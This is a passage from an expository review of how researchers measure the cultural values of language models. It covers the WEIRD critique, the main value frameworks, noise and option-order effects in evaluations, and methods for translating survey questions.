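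A narrow sample would do little harm if people everywhere gave similar results, so most of the article reviews experiments repeated in several societies. One tests the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Across 16 societies, American undergraduates were fooled the most, and needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked the same. San foragers of the Kalahari were not fooled. Another is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Students in industrialised countries typically offer 40–50% and often refuse offers below 30%. In some of the smallest societies, people made low offers and nobody refused them.

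The evidence on moral reasoning is the most relevant to language models. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning develops through three levels, from consequences for oneself, to the rules of one's group, to abstract principles of justice and individual rights. A review of data from 27 countries found the highest level in every Western urban sample and in no small-scale society. Schooling doesn't fully explain this, since lecturers at Kuwait University scored below typical Western adults. Henrich and colleagues think that Kohlberg's scale leaves out much of what other people count as morality, so these results needn't mean that most of the world is morally immature. They cite the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues, who distinguished an ethic of autonomy (harm and rights) from ethics of community (the duties of one's role) and divinity (purity and holiness).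 College-educated Americans reason almost entirely in terms of autonomy. Americans without a college education also use the other two ethics, so the difference exists within the United States as well.

The critique has two limits when applied to values tests. Henrich and colleagues left out research on personal values and personality because psychologists already expected those to vary. They also found similarities, such as the same five personality factors appearing in most of 51 countries, although the participants were again university students. They expect that humans share a great deal, and argue only that studying one kind of person cannot show which traits are universal.

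In *Weird people, yes, but also weird experiments*, one of the replies published with the article, Baumard and Sperber (2010) accept that the samples are too narrow but doubt that the games reveal deep differences in psychology. Players receive free money to share with a stranger and have to guess whose money it is. The Lamalera of Indonesia, who hunt collectively, may offer a lot because they see it as joint property, while the Tsimane and Machiguenga of South America, who grow food on their own, may offer little because they see it as theirs. All three groups could have the same sense of fairness. Baumard and Sperber suggest telling every group where the money came from and how the players are related, to see whether the differences remain.

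Their objection is strong for economic games and much weaker for a task like comparing two lines. It also applies to language models, which have to fill in whatever a short dilemma leaves out. If a Chinese and an American model differ over whether a son should move home, one of them may have answered as if the parents were ill. Adding a sentence about the parents' health to the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

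### Four frameworks for values

Nearly all tests of models' values use theories that social scientists developed for people. *GYROval* reviews fourteen of these tests. Five give a human questionnaire directly to the model, five use new questions based on an existing theory, and four draw on existing tests, surveys or question banks. Most rely on one of the first three frameworks below, while studies of moral judgement often use the fourth.

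| Framework | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inglehart–Welzel map | Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel's analysis of international opinion surveys | Two axes: traditional to secular-rational, and survival to self-expression |
| Schwartz values | Shalom Schwartz's theory of goals that all people and groups need, with tests in 20 countries by 1992 | Ten values, including self-direction, power, security, tradition and benevolence |
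| Hofstede dimensions | Geert Hofstede's analysis of surveys of IBM employees, published in 1980 | Originally four: power distance (acceptance of inequality), individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance |
| Moral foundations | Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who built partly on Shweder's three ethics | Concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity |

The Inglehart–Welzel map shows how much these scores depend on the people behind them. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, describe how to construct it. The analysis starts from each country's average answers to ten survey items, including happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, signing petitions and whether abortion is justifiable. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the weighted sum of the ten averages on which countries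 differ most ($PC_1$), and an uncorrelated sum on which they differ most after that ($PC_2$). The position of a country or a model is

$$x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01$$

A high $x$ means self-expression values (roughly trust, tolerance and political participation), and a low $x$ means a priority on economic and physical security. A high $y$ means secular-rational values, and a low $y$ means an emphasis on religion, national pride and deference to authority. The weights depend entirely on how countries differ, so an issue that divides people within every country but has similar national averages would have almost no effect on the map.

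Scores from different frameworks can't be converted into one another. As *GYROval* points out, a score on Schwartz's self-direction has no counterpart on a scale from sacred to secular. Even dimensions with similar names can cover different values. Schwartz's "tradition" is about respect for custom and religion, while the traditional end of the Inglehart–Welzel map also includes national pride. The frameworks also differ in whether they can describe individuals. Hofstede meant his dimensions to describe only countries, whereas a Schwartz questionnaire can give each person a profile.

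Countries that score high on individualism also tend to score high on self-expression, because both tend to rise with wealth. One score therefore predicts the other reasonably well for countries, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern in a language model. Some of the questions barely apply to a model, such as Hofstede's on how much time a job should leave for personal life.

Hofstede's framework also shows what an imposed etic can miss. In the 1980s the psychologist Michael Bond asked Chinese scholars to list the values most basic to Chinese people and used their lists to build a survey for many countries. One of the survey's dimensions matched none of Hofstede's four, and Hofstede later added it to his own list as long-term orientation.

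### The early placements of GPT

Two studies made the WEIRD critique central to research on language models. *Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari and colleagues, including Henrich, compared a model's answers on psychological measures with human data from many countries. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, the model's answers were outliers among the human data and most resembled those of WEIRD populations. Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five GPT models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and placed the models among 107 countries. All five were placed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, with an average position of (3.35, 0.50). Tao and colleagues attributed this to the training data.

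These results are dated, as OpenAI has long since replaced the models. Neither study was much use for comparing models by country of origin, because Tao and colleagues tested only one American company's products. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the test with twelve models from several countries and found the same general lean, but the results were often too noisy to trust a model's exact position.

A model can be closer to Sweden than to any other country on the map without being much like Sweden, because every point has a nearest country, even a point far from all of them. The map also reduces ten questions to two numbers, so a model could reach Sweden's position through a combination of answers that few Swedes would give.

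### Which people stand for a country?

Tao and colleagues compared models with national averages, but an average may not match anyone's actual views. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 to a question and the other half answer 5. A model that answers 3 would match the national average even though nobody in the country gave that answer.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared models with individuals instead. They used the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel to the 2023–24 European Social Survey, partly because models have probably memorised much of the better-known World Values Survey. They put the same questions, in English, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, counting one Mistral model twice because it ran at two reasoning settings. Each model answered 20 times, and its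 most common answer counted. On a question with $R$ possible answers, the alignment between a person who answered $a_p$ and a model that answered $a_m$ was

$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

Averaging over questions gives each person a score for each model. The models' overall averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, but they don't reliably show which model represents Europeans best, because the formula favours answers near the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76, and one that always answers 5 scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the highest averages, both tend to answer near the midpoint. The averages also don't group by the models' country of origin. Mistral Large scored 0.71 and Mistral's other model 0.58, while the American GPT models and the Chinese DeepSeek models all scored between 0.58 and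 0.61.

The differences between groups of people are more informative, and they were similar for models from all four companies. The models aligned more closely with people who were richer, more educated, less religious or more interested in politics. Muslims had the lowest alignment of any social group, 0.035 below the average. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights may explain part of this, since most models either refuse to answer them or favour equal rights. The largest gap was between countries, with alignment 0.09 higher for Swedes than for Bulgarians.

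That gap might only mean that Sweden has more educated, well-off and secular people. To check, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had about the same mix of 15 social characteristics. The differences between countries barely shrank. Country alone explained 7–28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model, at least as much as all 15 characteristics together. Country and characteristics combined explained 28–43%. So country matters more than any one of these characteristics, but most of the variation remains even among people who share a country and a social background.

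This helps with an older dispute in survey research, which Wightman and colleagues also review. Fischer and Schwartz hold that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations shape people more strongly than other groupings do. Both could be right, because people within a country can differ enormously even if no other grouping separates people's values better than nationality does.

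The result also depends on what counts as a value. The full set of questions includes opinions on topics such as climate change and European unification, which may reflect a country's politics and media more than its basic values. Country explained much less on the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory, which describe a person and ask "how much is this person like you?", than on the full set for the GPT and DeepSeek models and one of the two Mistral models. National differences would therefore seem less important in a study that used only abstract values than in one that used policy questions.

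The study covered only Europe and Israel and used one wording of each question. It also excluded eight questions, many of them controversial, that some models would not answer, so it may have missed some of the sharpest disagreements. Even so, the finding is a problem for using "the Chinese" or "the Americans" as a reference population. The same models could easily rank differently when compared with students surveyed in Shanghai than with farmers surveyed in Gansu.

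### Resemblance, service and common standards

Reports on the values of AI models often switch between three claims that each need separate evidence: that a model has values similar to those of people in its home country, that it serves users in other countries, and that it meets a standard meant for everyone.

Researchers need answers from a model's home population to find out whether the model resembles it. Wightman and colleagues had no American or Chinese respondents, so they couldn't test this for the GPT, Claude or DeepSeek models. Resemblance also isn't always desirable. The European Social Survey asks people whether they would feel ashamed of a gay family member. In a country where most people would, a model could raise its alignment score by giving the same answer.

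Whether a model serves users well depends mostly on whether its answers help them by their own standards. A model can match someone's values and still give bad advice because it lacks information about local pensions or housing. It can also give good advice despite having different values, as the shared practical advice on the Shenzhen dilemma suggests. The low scores for Bulgaria therefore don't show that Bulgarians get worse help. Wightman and colleagues worry that widespread use of these models will reinforce the values of people who are already privileged. That is plausible, but testing it would require observing what happens when people use the models.

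A common standard, such as refusing to help someone plan a murder, doesn't depend on survey answers. If most people in some country approved of a particular killing, a model that refused to help would still meet the standard. People who defend such a standard have to justify it by argument. They also have to specify it carefully, because even legal definitions of safety differ between countries.

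Universalists and relativists disagree about how much such a standard should cover. Triandis (2001), in *Cross cultural Psychology*, uses similar terms for two approaches to research. Cross-cultural psychologists assume that human minds work basically the same way everywhere, while cultural and indigenous psychologists use relativist frameworks. Those positions concern how to study people and don't imply a view of right and wrong. For example, a researcher can insist on studying filial piety in local terms and still think it wrong everywhere to beat a daughter who disobeys.

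A moral universalist can accept all the evidence in the WEIRD critique. The rarity of Kohlberg's highest level doesn't make reasoning from individual rights mistaken, just as wide support for slavery in many societies didn't make slavery acceptable. But the critique does undermine confidence that a rule is universal because it seems obvious to educated Westerners, since they are an unusual group.

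Relativists reply that every standard reflects some group's values, and that a company doesn't make its own rules neutral by calling them universal. They have a good point about questions like the Shenzhen dilemma, where several answers are defensible and local people understand the consequences best. But they have trouble saying whose standard should replace the company's. If they choose the national majority's, a Muslim in Sweden or a gay person in a conservative country still has to live with other people's values, just as they would under a foreign company's rules.

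Many people on both sides could accept a short list of prohibitions for every model, with models following their users' values on everything else, but they would still disagree about what belongs on the list. Someone who reasons from an ethic of divinity might want to prohibit mocking a sacred text, while someone who reasons only from autonomy would not.

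## How much of a measured difference comes from wording and answer format?

After researchers agree on which values to measure and whose answers to use as the standard, they still have to choose how to word the questions and how a model may answer. Changing the tone of an instruction or the order of the options can shift a model's score about as much as one country's average differs from another's. A gap between a Chinese and an American model therefore means little if rewording the test shifts either model's score by as much.

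### Noise compared with the spread between models

Nguyen and Ahmad found their twelve models' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map too noisy to read exactly, and they measured two sources of that noise, chance and wording. To measure chance, they asked each model the ten survey questions ten times with the same prompt, changing only the seed, a number that sets the software's random draws. To measure the effect of wording, they asked each question under 30 system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the question. The prompts used three tones (neutral, friendly and combative), each with ten slightly different descriptions of the respondent, such as an average human being or a typical person.

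For a model $m$ and a question $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The first two terms are the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts. The third is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. When the ratio is above 1, you can't reliably distinguish the model from the group average by asking the question once.

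Excluding refusals left 117 usable model-question pairs. The ratio had a median of 0.87 and a maximum of 5.56, and it exceeded 1 in 49 pairs and 2 in 14. Nine of the twelve models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, but larger models were not always steadier. The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on only two for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map and Qwen2.5-3B by 0.1.

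A reader of the published positions could easily mistake a mixture of such effects for a cultural difference. Under the neutral tone, the four Chinese models average 1.9 on the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, and the six American and French models that gave enough answers average −0.3. But the three highest-scoring of these ten models, two versions of Qwen and Google's Gemma2-2B, are also the three smallest. Without them, the gap falls from 2.2 to 0.7, which is much less than the shift a change of tone caused in Mistral-7B.

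The ratio itself needs some care. Suppose that the noise from seeds is 0.4, the noise from prompts 0.9 and the spread between models 1.0. The ratio is then 1.3, a clear failure. But independent sources of noise partly cancel, so it is their variances that add up, and the combined noise is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.98$$

By this calculation the same model just passes. Using the plain sum makes it easier to fail, although Nguyen and Ahmad argue that it makes a ratio above 1 a strict test of failure. They chose the sum as an upper bound on the noise, so a ratio below 1 means the answer is probably reliable, but a ratio above 1 doesn't show that the true ratio is above 1. The sum is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the root of the squares, so ratios above 1.41 fail under both calculations, while those between 1 and 1.41 may pass if the root of the squares is used.

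The ratio also applies to asking the question only once. Averaging over 30 independent prompts would reduce prompt noise from 0.9 to $0.9/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.16. The reduction would be smaller here because ten prompts share each tone. Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding a question with a bad ratio from cultural claims, but a bad ratio is often a reason to try more wordings.

The denominator is the bigger problem. It is the spread between the models in the study, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the cultural signal, but it also includes differences in the models' response biases, sizes and everything else. Adding one model with unusual answers would increase the spread and lower the other models' ratios without making their answers any steadier. The question of whether homosexuality is justifiable had a respectable median ratio of 0.57, partly because four models always gave the maximum answer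 of 10. On the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first under 25 of the other 29 prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad also point out that even a steady answer need not reflect culture.

AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic speakers, sometimes refused to rate how important God is, so one of the rewordings asked about "the role of God" instead. This made the result worse, raising the median ratio for that question across the models from 0.95 to 1.45.

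### Format changes as large as national differences

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind most cultural evaluations, using four American models and one French one. The first, stability, is that harmless changes to a test should not change its result. They took opinion questions with four ordered options and either reversed the order or changed whether the model replied with an option's label or its full text. These changes often moved a model's average over all the questions by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in human data. This is a large effect, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average. They also found instability in a simulated hiring task, in which models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, individualist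 or collectivist.

The second assumption is that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. Groupings based on only some of Hofstede's dimensions were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions were chosen. The third assumption is that a prompt can steer a model to adopt a culture's point of view. Even after Khan and colleagues optimised the prompts, the models answered erratically and in patterns unlike those of people.

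They also re-examined a study by Mazeika and colleagues, which made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not hold once models could say they were indifferent. When an indifferent model is forced to choose, something like the order of the options decides its answer, which is then mistaken for a value.

However, Khan and colleagues compared shifts within models to differences between human populations. When comparing models, it matters more whether their shifts are similar, because a shift shared by all the models does not change their order.

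### Why ranks can hold while levels shift

*GYROval* offers the best test of this so far. Its Russian developers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 224 short scenarios, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. Half set obedience against "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality, and half sacred values against secular ones. A model's score is the share of its answers that are emancipative or secular. The scenarios cover every combination of seven themes (such as family and work), eight narrower values, and four roles: the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges what someone else did. Twenty models answered in English. Eleven of them also answered a Russian translation and repeated the test at a different temperature.

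The developers ranked the models separately under each condition and measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's $W$. For $m$ rankings of $n$ models, where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of those sums,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

apart from a correction for ties. Identical rankings give 1, and random ones give $1/m$ on average. A $W$ of 0.5 would therefore be worthless with two rankings but fairly good with seven. The formula $(mW-1)/(m-1)$ converts it into the average correlation between pairs of rankings, which is easier to compare.

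| What varied | Number of rankings | $W$, emancipative | $W$, secular | $W$ by chance | Average correlation, emancipative / secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | .74 | .51 | .25 | .65 / .35 |
| Theme | 7 | .65 | .50 | .14 | .59 / .41 |
| Language | 2 | .95 | .90 | .50 | .90 / .79 |
| Temperature | 2 | .98 | .99 | .50 | .97 / .99 |

All of these figures are clearly above chance, but they varied widely. On average, the models favoured the scored answer 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. By theme, the rate ranged from 55% for science to 76% for family.

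To see how both can be true, write model $i$'s score in condition $c$ as

$$s_{ic} = v_i + g_c + d_{ic}$$

where $v_i$ is the model's general level, $g_c$ is the shift that all models share in that condition, and $d_{ic}$ is the model's own departure from it. When we subtract one model's score from another's, $g_c$ drops out. Two models swap places only if their own departures outweigh the gap between their general levels.

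Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 both as an agent (about 79% to 48%) and as a judge of others (88% to 72%). But the order of the French model Mistral Medium 3.1 and the Chinese model Qwen3-Max depended on the role. Mistral scored 79% as an agent and 80% as a judge, while Qwen scored 49% and 82%. A study that used only the agent scenarios would put Mistral 30 points ahead, and one that used only the judging scenarios would put Qwen slightly ahead.

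The ranking is therefore reliable mostly at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, while the Russian model T-Lite ranged from 19th to 4th on the emancipative axis. Some disagreement between roles is unavoidable because each role has its own scenarios. The developers estimated that even perfectly stable models would have an average correlation of .56 between roles on the secular axis. The observed correlation was .35, so the role itself also changed the models' order.

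*Repertoires, Not Scores* (2026) objects to treating all such shifts as a defect. People don't apply one fixed set of values everywhere, and on this view cultural competence means knowing which response suits which situation. The paper proposes dividing a model's shift across contexts that should matter by its shift across changes that shouldn't. A high ratio means the model adapts to the situation, and a ratio near 1 means it is merely unstable. Researchers would have to argue about which contexts should matter. The paper's argument is a good defence of models that answer differently as agents and as judges, but not of option-order effects, since no culture's values depend on which action is listed first.

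### A preference for the second option

GYROval showed every model the two options in the same order. Its developers could classify 141 of the 225 rows in the data (one scenario appears twice) by which option earned the point, and the second option earned it in 129 of those. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look emancipative and secular regardless of its values.

Suppose a model's preference for the second option adds $b_i$ to the chance of choosing it. This raises the score where the scored answer stands second and lowers it where the scored answer stands first. Over the classifiable rows, the average effect is

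$$\frac{129-12}{141}\,b_i \approx 0.83\,b_i$$

So about five sixths of the preference enters the score. If a model has the same preference in every role, theme and language, that preference becomes part of $v_i$ and makes the ranks look stable. Kendall's $W$ can't distinguish such a preference from stable values.

A model's preference for the first or second option can be large. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models pairs of responses to the same situation in both orders. Order significantly affected the choices of all 18 models that gave enough usable answers. Ten leaned towards the first option, by up to 15.7 percentage points, and eight towards the second, by up to 11.4. If the models with the strongest lean in each direction had identical values, a test arranged like GYROval would still put them about 22 points apart. The full range across GYROval's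 twenty models is 29 points.

That is a worst case, because the models in STONIC are mostly small, and many of GYROval's are commercial products that may show weaker order effects. GYROval's developers also ran a pilot that found no substantial order effect, but they kept no record of how many scenarios or which models it covered, so it is weak evidence. They plan to rerun some models with the options swapped, which doubles the number of queries to those models and cancels $b_i$. Zheng and colleagues, whose work GYROval reviews, suggest that models often favour a label such as "A" more than a position in the list, so the swap should also change the label on each option.

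Swapping the order of the options won't remove every effect of wording. GYROval's second options are longer on average (73 characters against 68) and contain nearly twice as many hedging words. A model that tends to choose cautious phrasing would favor that text in either position, and only rewriting the options would remove the advantage.

### Why 6,750 answers count as about 225

Most models answered each of GYROval's 225 rows 30 times, for a total of 6,750 answers per model. At temperature zero, a typical model repeated itself on about 99.5% of runs, so the 29 answers after the first on each row add almost no evidence.

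Statisticians handle this with the design effect. If $N$ answers come in groups of $k$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same group, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With 30 answers per scenario and the median correlation of .985, 6,750 answers give about as much information as 228 independent ones. For a model that scores 60%, the standard error is therefore 3.2 points, compared with 0.6 points if all 6,750 answers were independent. Raising the temperature makes the answers vary more but doesn't add new scenarios.

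Treating answers to the same scenario as independent can produce statistically significant differences that a correct analysis would not. GYROval compared English with Russian for eleven models on two axes, making 22 comparisons. When it treated every answer as independent, 11 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. When it treated each scenario as one observation, none were. The first analysis might support a claim that these 225 rows produce different answers in Russian, but not that Russian changes the models' values on similar scenarios.

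Models may also not be independent of each other. Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, both made by the Russian company Yandex, gave identical answers on all 214 rows where both answers were usable. Treating them as two Russian models would count one system twice when estimating what Russian models value.

Researchers with a fixed budget should usually use it to test more scenarios and to swap the order of the answer options. Wang and colleagues, whom GYROval cites, found that splitting a fixed number of runs between option orders gave slightly better results than using one order for all of them.

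### Letting models write freely

A researcher could also remove the answer options. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) used four formats for questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's framework: a forced choice, the same choice in reverse order, a forced answer in the model's own words, and a completely free reply. Reversing the order made answers inconsistent, and the models matched human cultures better when they could reply freely. Perhaps forced choices hide what a model would normally express. But free text takes more judgment to score, so the better match could partly come from the scoring.

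The most ambitious open-ended method is DOVE, from *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026). They collected about 15,000 texts by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States on 824 topics, such as the role of money in life, and had models write on the same topics. GPT-5.2 then identified the values expressed in each text, and software matched these to a codebook of values.

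Lee and colleagues used an algorithm to build their codebook from the texts, rather than taking it from Schwartz or Hofstede. The algorithm split codes that covered too much and merged codes that it rarely used. The first version had both "Filial Respect" and "Filial Piety", while the final one has only "Filial Devotion". This removes a duplicate, but merging could also erase a real distinction, such as Yeh's between caring for parents out of affection and obeying them out of duty.

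To compare a model with a culture, DOVE calculates how much work it would take to turn one distribution of values into the other. If $\pi_{ij}$ is the weight moved from value $i$ to value $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is the cost of that move, the method looks for the cheapest way to arrange the moves:

$$\min_{\pi \geq 0}\; \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\,\pi_{ij} \;+\; \text{penalties for weight left unmatched}$$

The method penalizes differences between closely related values only slightly, so a model's score changes little if it writes about thrift where people write about saving. Lee and colleagues say that this preserves the diversity within a culture, which national averages hide, but it does so only partly because the method first averages the values over all of a model's texts. A model that mixes duty and independence in every essay gets the same score as one that writes half its essays about duty alone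 and half about independence alone.

The DOVE paper tested whether the scores predict anything by correlating twelve models' scores on DOVE and four other tests with how well the models detected offensive content in different cultures. DOVE's average correlation was .32, against .16 for the World Values Survey and .24 for CDEval, a multiple-choice test based on Hofstede's dimensions. The other two tests had negative correlations. Even DOVE's .32 corresponds to only about a tenth of the variation, and twelve models is a small sample. A model could also be good at detecting offensive content without sharing the culture's values.

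STONIC shows most clearly how much a model's value profile depends on the answer format. For 5,144 situations, models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote their own answers. They also filled in a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values. Across 14 models, the ranking of values from the questionnaire was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the answers they wrote themselves (median correlation .04).

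That figure overstates the effect of format, because the questionnaire items and the situations also differ in content. When the situations were the same, ratings correlated with free answers at .43, free answers with choices at .50, and ratings with choices at .73. So content explained part of the mismatch, but format still mattered a lot. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, self-direction and conformity in the choices, and benevolence and security in the free answers. Someone could describe the same group of models as conformist, independent-minded or cautious, depending on the format.

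In one situation, the Chinese model GLM-4.7-Flash gave its highest rating to advice about personal growth and a support network, but it chose a different response in all eight comparisons. When it could write freely, it recommended a divorce lawyer. All three answers are sensible, and it isn't obvious which, if any, is the model's real view.

The values found in the free answers also depended on the scoring method. Chetvergov and colleagues tried five methods on the same texts. One found no value in 47% of them, while another found several values in 96%. Three human annotators who labelled 200 of the answers also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about .4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

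DOVE has the same weakness. Replacing GPT-5.2 with either of two other models lowered DOVE's correlation with the detection tasks only slightly, from .32 to .28 or .29, but all three models come from OpenAI. If they all miss values that a Chinese or Korean writer expresses indirectly, swapping one for another won't reveal it. Readers from each of the four countries could code a sample of the texts, which would show whether the model scores some countries' writing more accurately than others'.

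## How can a test be translated without changing what it asks?

Rewording an English question can change a model's score, and translation changes every word. Survey researchers have spent more than fifty years working out how to translate questions without changing their meaning. Most of their methods also work for tests of language models, although a few depend on respondents explaining how they understood the question.

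### One question in English and Chinese

Suppose a researcher wants to ask models this question: "Joy finds out that her brother has committed a burglary. What do you think, should she tell the police?" Someone translating it into Chinese has to make several choices.

| English | Chinese | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | *Qiáoyī*, which imitates the sound; a Chinese name; or, by mistake, the word for happiness | Whether the family seems foreign or Chinese |
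| brother | *gēge* (elder brother) or *dìdi* (younger brother) | Whether Joy would be reporting someone she should respect or someone she should look after |
| burglary | *rùshì dàoqiè*, entering a home to steal | The crime itself, since the English word can also cover breaking in to assault someone |
| you | *nǐ* (ordinary) or *nín* (polite) | How formal the conversation is |
| should | *yīnggāi* (everyday) or *yīngdāng* (the word Chinese laws use for a duty) | Whether the question sounds moral or legal |

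Only turning Joy into a noun is a mistake, but any of these choices could change the answer. A model might advise reporting a younger brother but not an elder one. Its answers to the two translations would look inconsistent, although it had answered two different questions.

### Translating back into English

The best-known check is back-translation. One bilingual person translates the test from English into, for example, Chinese, and another translates it back without seeing the original. The researcher then compares the two English versions, and so can check the Chinese test without reading Chinese. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, tested the method with 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam, and it became standard in psychology and medicine.

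Back-translation would be a poor check of the burglary question. A back-translator would probably write "should" for both Chinese words and might well write "brother" for both kinds of brother. The translation company cApStAn notes in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that formal and informal address both come back as "you". It also warns that literal translations tend to pass the check even when they work badly as questions.

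Brislin knew that a back-translation can match the original perfectly even when the translation is bad, and Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, lists his reasons. Both translators may treat the same two words as equivalent when they aren't really, such as "friend" and the Spanish "amigo". A good back-translator may make sense of a bad translation. A translation that keeps English grammar is easy to turn back into English but useless to people who speak only the other language.

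Brislin's results also show how indirect the check is. The number of errors raters found by comparing the two English versions correlated at .58 with the number bilingual raters found in the translation itself, so the two counts shared only about a third of their variation. When two raters compared the English versions, the one who found fewer errors caught only 51–64% of those on the other's list.

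Coulthard argues that expert translators make back-translation unnecessary, and had two of them translate a health questionnaire together. Back-translating an early draft revealed no new problems and missed many that the translators had already discussed. This evidence comes from only one questionnaire, and most researchers don't have two expert translators. In *Survey Translation and Back Translation*, Innovations for Poverty Action accepts most of these limits of back-translation but still values it for catching large changes of meaning.

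### Team translation

Mohler, Dorer and colleagues (2016), in *Translation*, advise researchers to examine the translation directly. They recommend TRAPD, a procedure from the work of the survey researcher Janet Harkness and colleagues, which has five parts:

1. **Translation.** Two or more translators work independently from the original.
2. **Review.** The translators and a reviewer meet, go through every question and settle on a version.
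3. **Adjudication.** Someone with final responsibility approves that version or sends it back.
4. **Pretesting.** The researchers try it on members of the population they want to study.
5. **Documentation.** At every stage, the team records problems and compromises.

Two translators might easily translate Joy's "brother" differently, and they would have to deal with the difference at the review meeting. A single translator might never notice that there was a choice.

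Many of the problems that Mohler and colleagues describe involve ordinary words. One country's team had to translate a question about "employees" who pretend to be ill. The closest single word covered only office staff, so the team wrote "employees and workers". When surveys in four countries asked people to rate their health, inconsistent translations of the answer "fair" produced different patterns of answers. Austria reused the German text of a 1985 question about demonstrations, so a mistranslation in that text made both countries' answers useless for comparison. If several laboratories tested their models on one faulty Chinese file, the error would likewise make all their results useless for comparison.

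The International Test Commission's *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) cover more than wording. Three of the 18 guidelines apply before the work starts, and five cover developing the new version. Four cover confirming that it works, including statistical checks for item bias. The other six cover administration, scoring and interpretation, and documentation.

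### Changing the original

TRAPD usually treats the English text as fixed. In decentering, both versions count equally, so a translation problem can be a reason to rewrite the English. Coulthard describes a 1963 survey in Laos by Fink, who could find nobody able to translate from English into Lao. Fink's translators translated the survey from English to Thai to Lao and back, and Fink revised the English where the versions diverged.

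For the burglary question, decentering might produce: "A woman finds out that her younger brother broke into a house and stole some jewellery. What is the right thing for her to do?" This version has no name to translate, specifies that the brother is younger and what he did, and avoids "you" and "should". Werner and Campbell, two of Brislin's colleagues, proposed rules for writing English that is easy to translate, including using short, simple sentences, repeating nouns instead of using pronouns, and avoiding metaphors and hypotheticals. Moral dilemmas are usually hypothetical, so they are probably harder to translate than most survey questions.

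Brislin used decentering to produce a version of a psychological scale in Chamorro, a language of Guam. The scale measures how far people present themselves in a flattering light. The process took three rounds of translation and more than 200 hours. Eighty bilingual students then answered the scale in English, in Chamorro or in a mixture of the two. The English group averaged 14.45 "true" answers and the Chamorro group 14.20. These averages are close, but with 20 students in each group and a standard deviation of about 5, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points.

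Decentering turns the English test into a new test, so researchers can no longer compare its results with older ones. It works well for new dilemmas but is awkward for the World Values Survey, which is useful largely because hundreds of thousands of people have already answered it.

### Translate, adapt or write locally?

*Questionnaire Design* (Harkness, Bilgen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between asking every population the same questions, asking different ones, and mixing the two. Close translation and decentering are ways of asking the same questions. They allow answers to be compared directly if the meaning stays the same, which is sometimes impossible. *Advancing Comparative Research* (Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey item about pride in one's country's social security system. Researchers asked people what they had in mind and found that the term meant different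 things in different countries. No choice of words would fix that, because the countries' institutions differ.

*Adaptation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016) defines adaptation as deliberately modifying a question to create a new one. A Chinese version of the burglary item might have the sister go to a respected uncle before the police, if that is what people in her position would consider. The adapted dilemma may be more realistic, but a gap between English and Chinese answers could come from adding the uncle. The researcher would need evidence that both versions measure the same thing.

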